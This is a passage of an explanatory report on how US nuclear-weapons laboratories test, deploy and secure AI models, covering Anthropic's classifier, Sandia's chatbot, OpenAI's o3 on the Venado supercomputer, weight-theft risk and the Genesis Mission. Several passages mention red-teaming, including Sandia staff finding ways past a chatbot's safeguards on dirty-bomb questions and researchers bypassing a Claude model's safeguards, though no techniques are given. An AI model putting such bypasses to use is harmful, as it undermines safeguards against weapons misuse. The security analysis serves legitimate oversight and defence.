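There is little public sign that Forum members have adopted the classifier. The Forum published an update on AI and nuclear security in January 2026, five months after Anthropic's announcement, and did not report that any member had adopted it. The update mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard, with a link to Anthropic's work, along with removing certain information from models and limiting the sensitive information that is publicly available for models to collect.

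The Forum's own research had moved to the security of civilian nuclear sites. In 2025 it funded a series of workshops that it held with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, according to *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), a paper that came out of the series. Experts there warned that progress on weapons questions would be difficult without access to highly classified information. The participants concentrated instead on civilian sites, particularly the theft of material and sabotage that could release radiation. They worried that a model might find a site's weak points by combining public documents, help plan an attack, or write convincing messages to deceive staff. A filter for questions about weapon design might not detect any of these uses.

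Some companies may have adopted the approach privately. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page states that the group releases material on this subject only after careful review, because publications could be hazardous. To copy the method, each developer would need the list and would also have to build and tune a classifier for its own products. NNSA's experts would then have to check another set of labels, and it is not publicly known whether the agency has offered to do this for anyone else.

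### NNSA and the government's model testing in 2026

NNSA's work with Anthropic became politically awkward in early 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out the company's technology within six months. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson who said that DOE was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that by September the dispute was in federal court and many agencies were still using Claude in some way. Neither article establishes whether NNSA still tests Claude. Anthropic can keep running the classifier on its own servers without NNSA, but it would need the agency's help to update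 the indicators.

Meanwhile, the government was expanding its testing of AI models through other agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed new agreements, which support testing in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is particularly useful for nuclear questions, because a model that refuses to answer may still contain the information.

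CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists. DOE and ten of its national laboratories belonged to it when it began in November 2024, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, a summary of a DOE announcement by the trade site Knowledge Hub Media. The taskforce is the clearest route by which NNSA's experts could take part in tests of other companies' models. CAISI has not said how many of its evaluations covered nuclear weapons or whether NNSA staff carried out any of them.

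President Trump set up a second voluntary programme through an order dated 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency separate from NNSA, decides which models have advanced enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order assigns no task to NNSA or DOE by name, but it allows the lead agencies to coordinate with others.

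The tests that followed also concerned hacking. The White House finalised them in August, according to Rozen's (2026) Reuters report, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. It had still not published the framework in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. NNSA's work with Anthropic had a similar weakness, because outsiders could not check the list of indicators or the labels.

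Another change in June removed an instruction that had supported testing AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) cancelled and replaced President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which had called on DOE and other agencies to carry out AI safety tests in classified settings. The new memorandum calls for the Secretary of Energy and other officials to form partnerships that help companies protect their AI technology, which may include joint red-team exercises. It contains no specific instruction to test models for nuclear weapons knowledge, though a classified annex was to follow. NNSA can still do such testing, and developers can request it through CAISI or directly from the agency.

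## Commercial chatbots for laboratory scientists, 2024–2026

While NNSA's experts were testing Claude for dangerous knowledge, the laboratories began giving employees chatbots for everyday work. Staff use them on unclassified networks to write code, summarise documents and draft reports. By July 2025 about 27,000 people at Sandia and Livermore had access to one.

### SandiaAI Chat

Sandia opened its chatbot, SandiaAI Chat, to its workforce in May 2024. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2025), Sandia was the first site in the nuclear security enterprise, meaning NNSA's laboratories and factories, to offer employees such a tool. Employees may use it for questions involving only certain types of "sensitive unclassified" information. This category covers information that is not secret but that law or government policy requires the laboratory to protect, such as personal records, export-controlled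 engineering data and other companies' trade secrets.

Sandia Lab News' *SandiaAI chat* reports that a laboratory team began meeting in late October 2023, wrote the tool's software in 27 working days and tested it for six months. The cybersecurity staff wondered whether they could get the model to explain how to build a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material. They found a few ways around its safeguards and reported them to Microsoft, which hosts the model. Sandia's information security manager then documented the tests for the official who authorises new systems at NNSA's Sandia Field Office. The official approved the tool within two weeks.

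Microsoft's filters continue to flag suspicious requests, and Sandia's IT staff check them. In the tool's early months, the staff found only false alarms. This is unsurprising because people at the laboratory have legitimate reasons to ask about explosives and radiation.

Employees asked SandiaAI Chat more than 106,000 questions in its first month, according to Microsoft's *Sandia saves employees countless hours a month* (2025). By October 2025, about 15,200 people had asked it nearly 4 million questions, Sandia Lab News (2025) reported. An average of 5,600 people used it each week, about a third of the nearly 17,000 employees with access. These figures work out at roughly ten questions per user per week.

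In August 2025 Sandia let all users of the chatbot upload their own files. Stefan Domino, a fluid dynamics expert, used the feature to try out ideas for a separate language model that the three weapons laboratories are developing together. Domino wrote questions that the chatbot could not answer from its training, then uploaded the missing information and checked whether the answers improved. Domino also learned something about how misleading documents can corrupt a model's answers.

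A human resources specialist used the same feature to sort more than 400 comments by theme and found that the chatbot had wrongly duplicated several of them. "Most people believe what generative AI tells them, and that's bad," project manager Mike Vigil said in Sandia Lab News' *SandiaAI Chat*. By then, some divisions were testing a version that answers questions about laboratory policy from Sandia's documents and links to the relevant page so that users can check the answer. Researchers most often asked for a way to connect their own programs directly to the model, which Sandia was still working on.

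### The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam

In February 2025 DOE held the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam, at which scientists from nine laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, tried out models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic provided Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week. Anthropic planned for scientists to try the model on problems from their own research at each stage of the work, from searching the literature and proposing hypotheses to planning experiments, writing code and analysing results.

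Anthropic expected to use the scientists' feedback to improve Claude, and the event was a cheap way to get expert opinion on difficult problems. It also gave the laboratories a chance to find out which tasks were worth paying for help with.

Research problems are a more realistic test than exam questions, but they are harder to score. A scientist can judge in an afternoon whether a proposed experiment looks sensible, but not whether it will work. Results from different fields are also hard to compare unless everyone uses the same scoring method, and Anthropic's announcement did not describe one. The event is therefore better evidence of interest in the models than of their benefits, which take longer studies to measure.

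### Subscriptions for whole laboratories

In July 2025, Livermore expanded its use of Claude for Enterprise, the business version of Anthropic's chatbot, from a smaller deployment to all of its roughly 10,000 staff. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* (2025) called this one of the largest such deployments in DOE's laboratory system. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* described the deal as part of a wider effort by AI companies to build closer ties with the laboratories.

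Argonne, a DOE laboratory near Chicago that does not design weapons, built its own chatbot but replaced it in August 2025 with Ask Sage, a commercial platform that gives government customers access to models from several companies. Ask Sage said Argonne chose the platform because it had wider capabilities, made collaboration easier and could serve a large organisation.

In December 2025, as DOE was signing memoranda of understanding with AI companies, Google offered scientists at all 17 laboratories access to a more specialised tool, AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses and research plans. Google planned to add other tools in 2026, including AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms.

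| Laboratory | Product | Reach | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | SandiaAI Chat, using OpenAI models | Nearly 17,000 with access; about 15,200 had tried it by October 2025 | May 2024 |
| Livermore | Claude for Enterprise | About 10,000 with access | July 2025 |
| Argonne | Ask Sage | Whole laboratory | August 2025 |
| All 17 laboratories | Google's AI co-scientist | Offered to scientists | December 2025 |
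| Lawrence Berkeley | Claude | Number of users not public | Available by February 2026 |

Companies usually announce how many people have access to a product. Sandia's figures show that this can be much higher than the number who use it. If people at Livermore used Claude at Sandia's rate, about 3,300 would use it in a typical week.

### Where the questions go and what users may enter

Questions that Sandia employees ask SandiaAI Chat go to a part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that Sandia controls, where a copy of an OpenAI model runs on Microsoft's hardware. Vigil told Sandia Lab News that only Sandia has access to the questions and answers, and that the model does not learn from them. R&D World, a trade magazine, also reported that nobody uses them to train public models.

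John Zepper, Sandia's chief information officer, told Microsoft that the laboratory takes a "snapshot" of each new model instead of connecting to a public one. Sandia still depends on Microsoft, which limits how many questions the laboratory can send at once, so the developers added delays too short for users to notice.

Claude for Enterprise is a more conventional subscription, so the customer relies more on the contract to protect its data. Anthropic's standard business terms prohibit training on customers' material. The terms of Livermore's own contract, including how long Anthropic may keep a question and who may read it, are not public.

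Government customers also rely on FedRAMP, a federal programme that checks the security of cloud services. Its strictest level, High, covers the most sensitive unclassified data. Argonne chose Ask Sage partly because it had this approval, according to ExecutiveBiz. Each laboratory decides who gets an account. Sandia, for instance, made SandiaAI Chat available to nearly its whole workforce after the field office approved the system.

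These arrangements do not allow anyone to enter classified information. If an employee types a secret into an unclassified chatbot, the laboratory has to find and remove every copy. That is harder if an outside company holds some of the copies, which is a good reason for Sandia to keep its employees' questions in an area it controls.

Anthropic's general policy also forbids designing weapons, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government. The company has relaxed some rules for government customers, for example to let them analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence. Yet Livermore designs nuclear weapons, and Anthropic listed nuclear deterrence first among the research areas that Claude would help there. The policy and the announcement are compatible if staff use Claude only for supporting work, such as general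 materials science or project planning. It is not publicly known where Livermore and Anthropic draw the line, or whether the laboratory has an exception.

### When harmless facts add up to a secret

A user can enter only unclassified information and still end up with something classified. Under the executive order that governs most classified US information, officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that needs protection and is not revealed by the individual facts. DOE applies the same principle to information about nuclear weapons.

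Suppose a purchase order shows a laboratory buying an unusual alloy, a travel record shows that an engineer from one warhead programme visited the supplier, and a calendar gives the date of a vibration test. Each document might be unclassified, but together they could reveal which warhead is getting a new part, what the part is made of and when it will be ready.

People could always make such connections, but a chatbot makes it easier. An employee can upload a folder of documents and ask for a summary, and the summary may contain a connection that nobody had written down before. The employee may not recognise the answer as secret, particularly if their job gives them no need to know about the warhead. A filter that checks each question separately would probably miss the problem too, because each question looks harmless.

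A foreign intelligence service that obtained the record of nearly 4 million questions from a weapons laboratory could learn a good deal about what the laboratory's staff are working on and where they are stuck, even if no single question contains a secret.

Laboratories can reduce the risk by limiting which documents a chatbot can search and by having trained staff review its output before anyone shares it widely. Sandia's test of a search tool for policy and personnel documents is a fairly cautious start, since those documents are less likely than engineering files to reveal a weapons secret when combined. There are no public figures on how often a laboratory chatbot has produced classified information in this way.

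### The 2026 dispute over Claude

In December 2025 Anthropic hoped to expand its work with DOE. On 27 February 2026 President Trump issued an order against the company's technology. Claude was available at the time across Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, ended an agreement that had made Claude available throughout the government.

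It was unclear what the laboratories had to do. Trump's order applied to federal agencies, but nearly everyone at Livermore works for a contractor. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth separately declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He did not define "commercial activity" or explain which partners the ban covered. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported that research organisations were considering freezing new uses of Claude, separating accounts by contract and testing other companies' models.

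Salem reported that by early March DOE was reviewing its Anthropic contracts. Anthropic sued on 9 March and named DOE and Energy Secretary Chris Wright among the defendants. Its complaint listed several agencies that had already moved to stop using Claude, including GSA, the Treasury and the State Department, but not DOE. This omission suggests, but does not prove, that the laboratories still had access then.

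On 26 March Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) took effect after seven days and restored the situation that existed before 27 February. The law firm Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* lists DOE among the agencies bound by the injunction. GSA reinstated Anthropic in response. The injunction did not require any agency to keep buying Claude, so DOE could still have moved to another supplier for ordinary business reasons.

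A separate government action interrupted access to Anthropic's newest models. After Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it and the more powerful Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all users on 12 June. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned on 30 June, while Mythos 5 was available only to government-approved US organisations. A ban on foreign nationals is especially awkward for DOE's open-science laboratories, which employ and host many researchers from abroad. The episode also showed that customers can lose a company-hosted model within hours over a dispute that does not involve them.

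During the summer Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different legal power (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude off its own systems and out of work that others do for it. The ruling does not stop DOE from using Claude, but the laboratories also carry out projects for the Pentagon, so staff may need to use one model for a DOE project and another for a military one.

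Anthropic's relationship with DOE appears to have survived the president's order. In October 2026 Anthropic was one of 11 companies that together promised $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a consortium supporting DOE's Genesis Mission, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Scientists at Livermore and Berkeley can therefore probably still use Claude for unclassified DOE work, though there is no public confirmation that they can, or that the order ever cut off their access.

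## OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer

Laboratory staff may not ask the chatbots they use for everyday work about Restricted Data, because those chatbots run on unclassified networks. In 2025 OpenAI made such questions possible at Los Alamos by supplying a copy of o3, one of its reasoning models, to run on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. A reasoning model works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it better than earlier chatbots at mathematics, physics and programming.

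Most public information about the arrangement comes from OpenAI, the laboratory and NNSA, which all have reasons to present it favourably. The main independent account is *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox report based on a visit to Los Alamos in January 2026.

### From biosecurity tests to an agreement

OpenAI and Los Alamos began with a biology project, announced in July 2024, to test whether GPT-4o, which could take in images and speech as well as text, would help people do practical laboratory work. In earlier research, GPT-4 had given people "mild uplift" in finding information that could lead to a biological threat, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024). That research used only written tasks, and writing down the steps of an experiment is much easier than carrying them out.

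In the new test, participants would follow a harmless procedure, such as putting foreign genes into an organism, growing cells or separating them in a centrifuge. If they got stuck, they could show GPT-4o their equipment through a camera. Researchers would measure how much the model improved completion and accuracy, to gauge how much it might help with more dangerous work. OpenAI (2024) planned to test both experts and novices, whereas the laboratory described a test of experts. Novices matter more because the main fear is that a model could let someone without training make a biological weapon. OpenAI mentioned the work again when it announced the Venado agreement, and twice more by July 2026, but gave no results.

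Interest then spread to physics. In October 2024 Los Alamos published a report on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and researchers from Los Alamos and Livermore visited the company, according to a timeline in OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*. Brian Spears, who directs AI work at Livermore, described a first session with a reasoning model at an event recorded in OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025). Spears asked how a steel bar responds to very high pressure, then made the problem steadily harder. The model handled questions that Spears rated at undergraduate and then graduate level. For the full three-dimensional problem, it wrote out the equations and recommended Hydra, an export-controlled Livermore simulation code that had taken Spears three years to learn, but it could not run Hydra itself. A laboratory that wanted to connect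 such a model to its own codes and data would have good reason to run the model on its own computers.

OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. OpenAI was to work with Microsoft to install "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. The company listed uses in basic science, medicine, energy and cybersecurity, and described the laboratories' nuclear security work as reducing the risk of war and securing weapons and materials. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) disclosed the same day that Venado was about to become a classified computer, which OpenAI did not mention. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported that OpenAI presented the deal as part of its effort to work with the Trump administration, which had taken office ten days earlier.

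### The delivery and the change of network

Keating reported that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing o3's weights. OpenAI and the laboratory did not mention the delivery when they announced the launch three months later. It is not public how many briefcases there were, who employed the guards, or whether the files were encrypted.

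Sources disagree about when Venado moved to the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (1 May 2025) described the move as under way. Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing there, said that the laboratory had always planned the move but that it had "happened quickly" because AI was advancing so fast. A laboratory newsletter from June put the move in the future because it reprinted January's announcement. On 28 August, the laboratory and NNSA both wrote that Venado had moved "earlier this year". Keating dates the move to August and writes that scientists had initially used the system for a wide range of research.

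If Keating's date is right, o3 may have run on an unclassified machine for up to three months. The laboratory's May article is stronger evidence for an earlier start, because it was published at the time. Both accounts could be roughly right, since disconnecting a supercomputer from one network and getting it approved for secret work on another can take months. The laboratory may have begun the switch in spring and opened the machine to weapons researchers in August.

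The model launched on Venado on 28 August. Los Alamos National Laboratory identified it as o3, while NNSA (2025), in an almost identical text, referred only to "o-series reasoning models". Laboratory director Thom Mason called it the first time that OpenAI's reasoning models had served national security work on a government computer like Venado. His claim is limited to OpenAI's models and to that kind of computer, and NNSA had been testing Anthropic's Claude in a top secret cloud since 2024. The Los Alamos deployment differed from that testing in that the model went onto the laboratory's own machine and scientists were to use it for their work instead of probing it for dangerous knowledge.

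### Venado's hardware and uses

Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Venado in 2024 with two kinds of Nvidia chip. Its 2,560 Grace Hopper superchips each combine a general-purpose processor with a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most large AI models. Its 920 Grace CPU superchips, each with 144 processor cores, suit programs that do not run well on graphics processors. The machine can therefore run both a language model and conventional simulations.

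Venado was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer at the launch and ranked 22nd when Keating wrote about it. Keating puts its speed at around 10 exaflops, or 10 quintillion calculations a second. A machine that reached that speed on Linpack, the equation-solving test behind the ranking, would be first by a wide margin, so the figure must refer to the less precise arithmetic that AI models can use. It is therefore a poor guide to how fast Venado runs a weapons code.

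Los Alamos listed plutonium ageing and guardrails against biological threats among Venado's new uses. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal from within, so NNSA needs to know how long the pits in old warheads will keep working. Los Alamos did not explain which parts of the plutonium or biological work involve o3. A language model might help a scientist write code, interpret measurements or plan an experiment, but a physics simulation would normally predict how an aged pit behaves.

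Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Keating that scientists can "take a weapon and give it the disease that we want" and then explode it a thousand different ways. He was describing simulation, which the laboratories were doing long before o3 arrived. Mike Lang, director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, talked more directly about AI. He suggested that, besides helping to keep existing weapons working, applying AI to classified data might help scientists find a high explosive that is less likely to go off by accident, or make components cheaper and safer to manufacture.

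Staff use o3 from their desktop computers, typing questions much as they would in the public ChatGPT. Keating writes that the chatbot now has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data. The laboratory has not disclosed which files o3 can open, and a model on a classified network cannot necessarily read everything stored there. Keating also saw a robotic library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data that the laboratory considers too sensitive for an accessible network, so o3 probably cannot read at least some of the archive.

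### Demand, displaced research and the next machines

Grider said demand for the tool was overwhelming from the start: "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." As head of the computing division, which scientists have to go through to use Venado, Grider is well placed to know, but also has an interest in showing that the laboratory needs more computers. Los Alamos has not published the number of users, the number of questions or the share of the machine that o3 uses, so outsiders cannot compare its popularity with that of Sandia's chatbot. Some of the early use may have been pent-up demand from weapons scientists who had never been able to put a classified problem to a frontier model.

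The move cut off a number of open research projects, according to Keating. Los Alamos has not published a list of them, but work from Venado's first year suggests what unclassified users lost. Danny Perez's team, for example, used it to build fast models of how atoms in a material push and pull on one another. The training data came from thousands of slow quantum-mechanical calculations, and the team's software chose the atomic arrangements that would improve the model most. Venado could run tens of thousands of these calculations a day and produce a new model within 24 hours instead of weeks. One use was predicting how materials would behave in the walls of a fusion reactor. Another team was studying how materials break, and hoped to link its models to AI agents and automate parts of the research, Los Alamos reported.

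Some projects may have moved to other computers, and some of the methods are probably just as useful in classified work. Chadwick's statement that Venado's move was always planned suggests that open users had only temporary access, but they seem to have lost it sooner than they expected.

Replacing Venado for open research is taking longer than Los Alamos first indicated. In August 2025 the laboratory planned to install another AI supercomputer for basic scientific research in 2026. Keating reported in April 2026 that two machines, Mission for weapons work and Vision for open science, would debut that summer. In July, however, NNSA (2026) said they would be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. Only a first server with Nvidia's new Vera processor was due at Los Alamos that summer, for testing. Open researchers who lost Venado in 2025 may therefore wait two or three years for a replacement.

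Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both computers on Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, and NNSA expects them to run AI agents as well as simulations. They may arrive as Venado is wearing out. Grider said supercomputers at Los Alamos now last about three to five years, down from five or six, so Venado would be due for retirement between 2027 and 2029. The laboratory would then have to move o3 to Mission, replace the model or do without it.

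### Whether a newer model has replaced o3

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has deployed a successor to o3 on Venado. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) said in December 2025 that the company had deployed "advanced reasoning models" on Venado. Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science work, said that month that the company had installed "one of our frontier models" there. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) repeated the phrase "advanced reasoning models" in July 2026 and named no successor. The plural could mean that Venado has more than one model, or it could be loose wording.

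The clearest hint that Venado was not running a model newer than o3 comes from a 2026 letter in which OpenAI urged the government to secure computing power for frontier AI. OpenAI gave Venado as an example of the benefits and called o3 its "then-frontier" model. A newer model on Venado would have made a better example, though security rules might have kept OpenAI from mentioning it.

If the copy on Venado still dates from May 2025, it is far behind OpenAI's newer models. The company had released GPT-5.2 by December 2025. At the event that month, Spears showed how a newer model had written and run its own code to explore a simplified fusion problem, and estimated that a few hours of this had replaced months of work. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Weapons scientists can use the company's public models for unclassified questions, but they may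 have to rely on a much weaker one for classified work.

### Why a frontier model fits in a briefcase

OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes. A portable drive the size of a pack of cards can hold that. Storing each weight in one byte would halve the file, usually with a small loss of quality.

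Sending 2 terabytes over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours, so the file's size does not explain why OpenAI delivered the weights in briefcases. If Venado was already off the internet, OpenAI had to deliver them by hand. Even if it was not, the company would have had good reason to keep such a valuable file off public networks.

Running the model takes far more equipment than carrying it. The weights must be in fast memory next to the graphics processors, and a standard Grace Hopper superchip has 96 gigabytes of the fastest kind. The hypothetical model would need at least 21 superchips, or perhaps 32 with room for users' text. At 32 superchips each, Venado could hold 80 copies if it did nothing else. The laboratory would probably run several copies to serve many people at once, so one delivery can lead to many copies of the weights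 inside the machine, even if nobody makes a backup.

### Who controls the copy

It is unclear who signed the agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that it had signed with "the U.S. National Laboratories", Los Alamos wrote that it had itself entered a partnership, and Axios called it a deal with the government. If the other party is Triad, the contractor that runs Los Alamos, the agreement may have to pass to a new operator when Triad's contract ends in October 2028.

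OpenAI most likely kept ownership of the model and licensed the laboratory to use it, as software companies usually do. But Venado's administrators can do many things with an ordinary file that a licence may forbid. The table compares what possessing the model makes possible with what is publicly known about the licence terms.

| Matter | What possession makes possible | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The laboratory can run the model without OpenAI's help | Not public |
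| Users | Administrators can open it to anyone on the network | Researchers at the three weapons laboratories; any limits on them are not public |
| Uses | Users can ask about any subject unless a filter stops them | OpenAI promised to review nuclear security uses; whether the contract requires this is not public |
| Copies | Administrators can make backups or move the model to another computer, such as Mission | Not public |
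| Updates | Someone must bring in a new file and get it through security | Not public, including whether OpenAI owes any |
| Alteration | Staff can fine-tune the model or weaken its refusals | Not public |
| Records | The laboratory can store every question and answer | Not public, including whether OpenAI's cleared staff may read them |
| Deletion | The laboratory can delete the model or keep it indefinitely | Not public |
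| Theft | The laboratory would probably find out first | Not public, including any duty to tell OpenAI and who bears the loss |
| Price and duration | The model keeps working if payment stops | Not public |

This assumes that the laboratory received the weights in a form it can read and copy. OpenAI could instead have encrypted them so that only approved processors could unlock them, or added software that stops the model after a certain date. Either measure would give the company some remote control, but the laboratory might not accept a weapons research tool with such a lock. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it used such measures.

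As with any local copy, OpenAI cannot monitor o3 on Venado from its own offices. If the company found that a kind of prompt got past o3's safeguards, it would have to warn the laboratory and rely on staff there to act. OpenAI employees with clearances could visit and inspect the system, but only with permission to see the particular work.

This independence is a large part of the attraction for the laboratory. Whatever its contract allows, OpenAI could not withdraw o3 within hours, as Anthropic did with two Claude models in June 2026, unless it had built in a lock.

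Getting the copy back would also be difficult. Once a drive has been connected to a classified computer, security staff normally treat it as classified, so the laboratory may not be able to return the contents of the briefcases. OpenAI would probably have to accept the laboratory's word that it had erased the model, or send a cleared employee to watch. If staff had fine-tuned the copy on weapons data, the new weights might themselves be classified. Most OpenAI employees would then be barred from seeing the model, even if the company owned it.

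### The risk of theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study, describes 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights, from hacking to bribing employees. It recommends that companies keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, cut the number of people who can access them, and use hardware that protects the weights even while the model is running.

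Some of this is hard to do in a commercial data centre. Its servers have to answer questions from the public, so an attacker anywhere in the world has a possible way in. The company also needs copies in several places and engineers who can work on them. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave. At 10 megabits a second, a hundredth of the office speed above, stealing a 2-terabyte file would take more than 18 days, which gives the company time to notice.

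Venado has no connection to the public internet, and the people who work on it have been through background investigations. The laboratory also has armed guards and long practice in controlling what people carry in and out. A thief would most likely need help from someone inside. The main worry is the administrators who can read the file containing o3's weights from storage, and anyone who handles backups or discarded drives. Ordinary users are less of a concern because asking o3 questions does not give them the file.

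In the 1990s, a Los Alamos scientist copied nuclear weapons codes from the classified network onto portable tapes, and investigators never recovered all of the tapes. No court found that the scientist had given them to another country, but the case shows that a disconnected network does not stop someone with legitimate access from removing a large file. A drive that can hold o3 is smaller than those tapes.

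OpenAI kept its own copy of o3 when it added one at Los Alamos. The weapons laboratory is probably the more secure of the two sites, but even a very secure second site adds some risk. If the chance of theft in a year is *p* at the company and *q* at the laboratory, and the two are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one copy is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is close to *p* + *q* when both are small. As an illustration, if *p* were 5 percent and *q* were 0.5 percent, the total would be about 5.5 percent. Every further laboratory or military network that receives a copy adds risk in the same way.

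The harm from a theft of the weights also changes over time. In May 2025 o3 was among the most capable models in the world, and a foreign government or rival company would have gained a great deal from stealing it. The original weights become less valuable with each new generation of models. But if the laboratory had fine-tuned a version on warhead data, a thief might be able to extract some of that data from it long after o3 was obsolete.

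## The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. It is a plan to connect DOE's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories with AI models from many companies, whereas OpenAI's agreement with Los Alamos put one company's model on one computer. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, directs it. Its official goal is to double the productivity of American research within ten years. Most of the programme concerns civilian science, but seven of the 26 research challenges that DOE first published deal with nuclear weapons and national security.

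### What the order tells DOE to build

The founding executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It instructs the Secretary of Energy to run an "American Science and Security Platform" with these parts:

- supercomputers at the national laboratories and secure cloud computing
- foundation models for particular sciences, meaning large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks
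- agents, which are models set up to carry out many steps by themselves, such as running simulations and evaluating the results
- software for prediction, simulation and design
- scientific datasets, including open, government and company data
- laboratory and factory equipment that AI can direct

The parts are meant to work together. A model trained on government data might propose a new alloy, an agent would simulate it, a robotic laboratory would make a sample, and the measurements would improve the next proposal.

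The order sets deadlines in days, which work out as follows:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 national challenges for the platform |
| 22 February | Identify the computers, storage and networks available |
| 24 March | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies |
| 22 July | Review the robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct |
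| 21 August | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
| 24 November | Send the president a first annual report |

The August deadline is soft because DOE only has to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version by then, and only if it has the money.

Outside partners who want to use the data, models or computers must follow common cybersecurity rules and comply with classification, privacy and export-control law. DOE must vet users to "the highest standards". The order leaves the details to DOE, which must write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, and standard agreements for sharing data and models. The hardest intellectual property question left to DOE is who owns an invention that comes out of an experiment directed by AI, since a laboratory may have supplied the data and equipment, a university the idea, and a company the model.

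An executive order also cannot provide new money or legal powers, as the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, noted in a commentary. DOE therefore depends on Congress, other agencies and companies for much of what the order describes.

### The platform so far

DOE presented the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July 2026. Some attendees were disappointed to see a recorded video, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Researchers sign in with their institutional accounts, choose a model through a "Model Access Gateway", and receive a key that lets their programs use it. They do not have to wait for their institution to buy access. DOE also promised simulation agents, laboratory datasets and a standard way for users to connect their own tools.

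The single sign-on was hard to set up because different contractors run the laboratories, and a shared login requires them to accept one another's checks on users. Gina Tourassi, who leads computing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, told FedScoop that it had been an administrative problem as well as a technical one.

The *American Science Cloud*, the Department of Energy (DOE) system behind the login, links models, data and computers across the laboratories. The first funding round opened it to 342 organisations, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*. DOE's *FACT SHEET* (2026) for the mission's first anniversary reports that the department has also switched on Lux, an AI supercomputer at Oak Ridge. The fact sheet calls Lux an "SI supercomputer" because DOE now calls AI "Super Intelligence", but the term does not mean that Lux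 runs a superhuman model.

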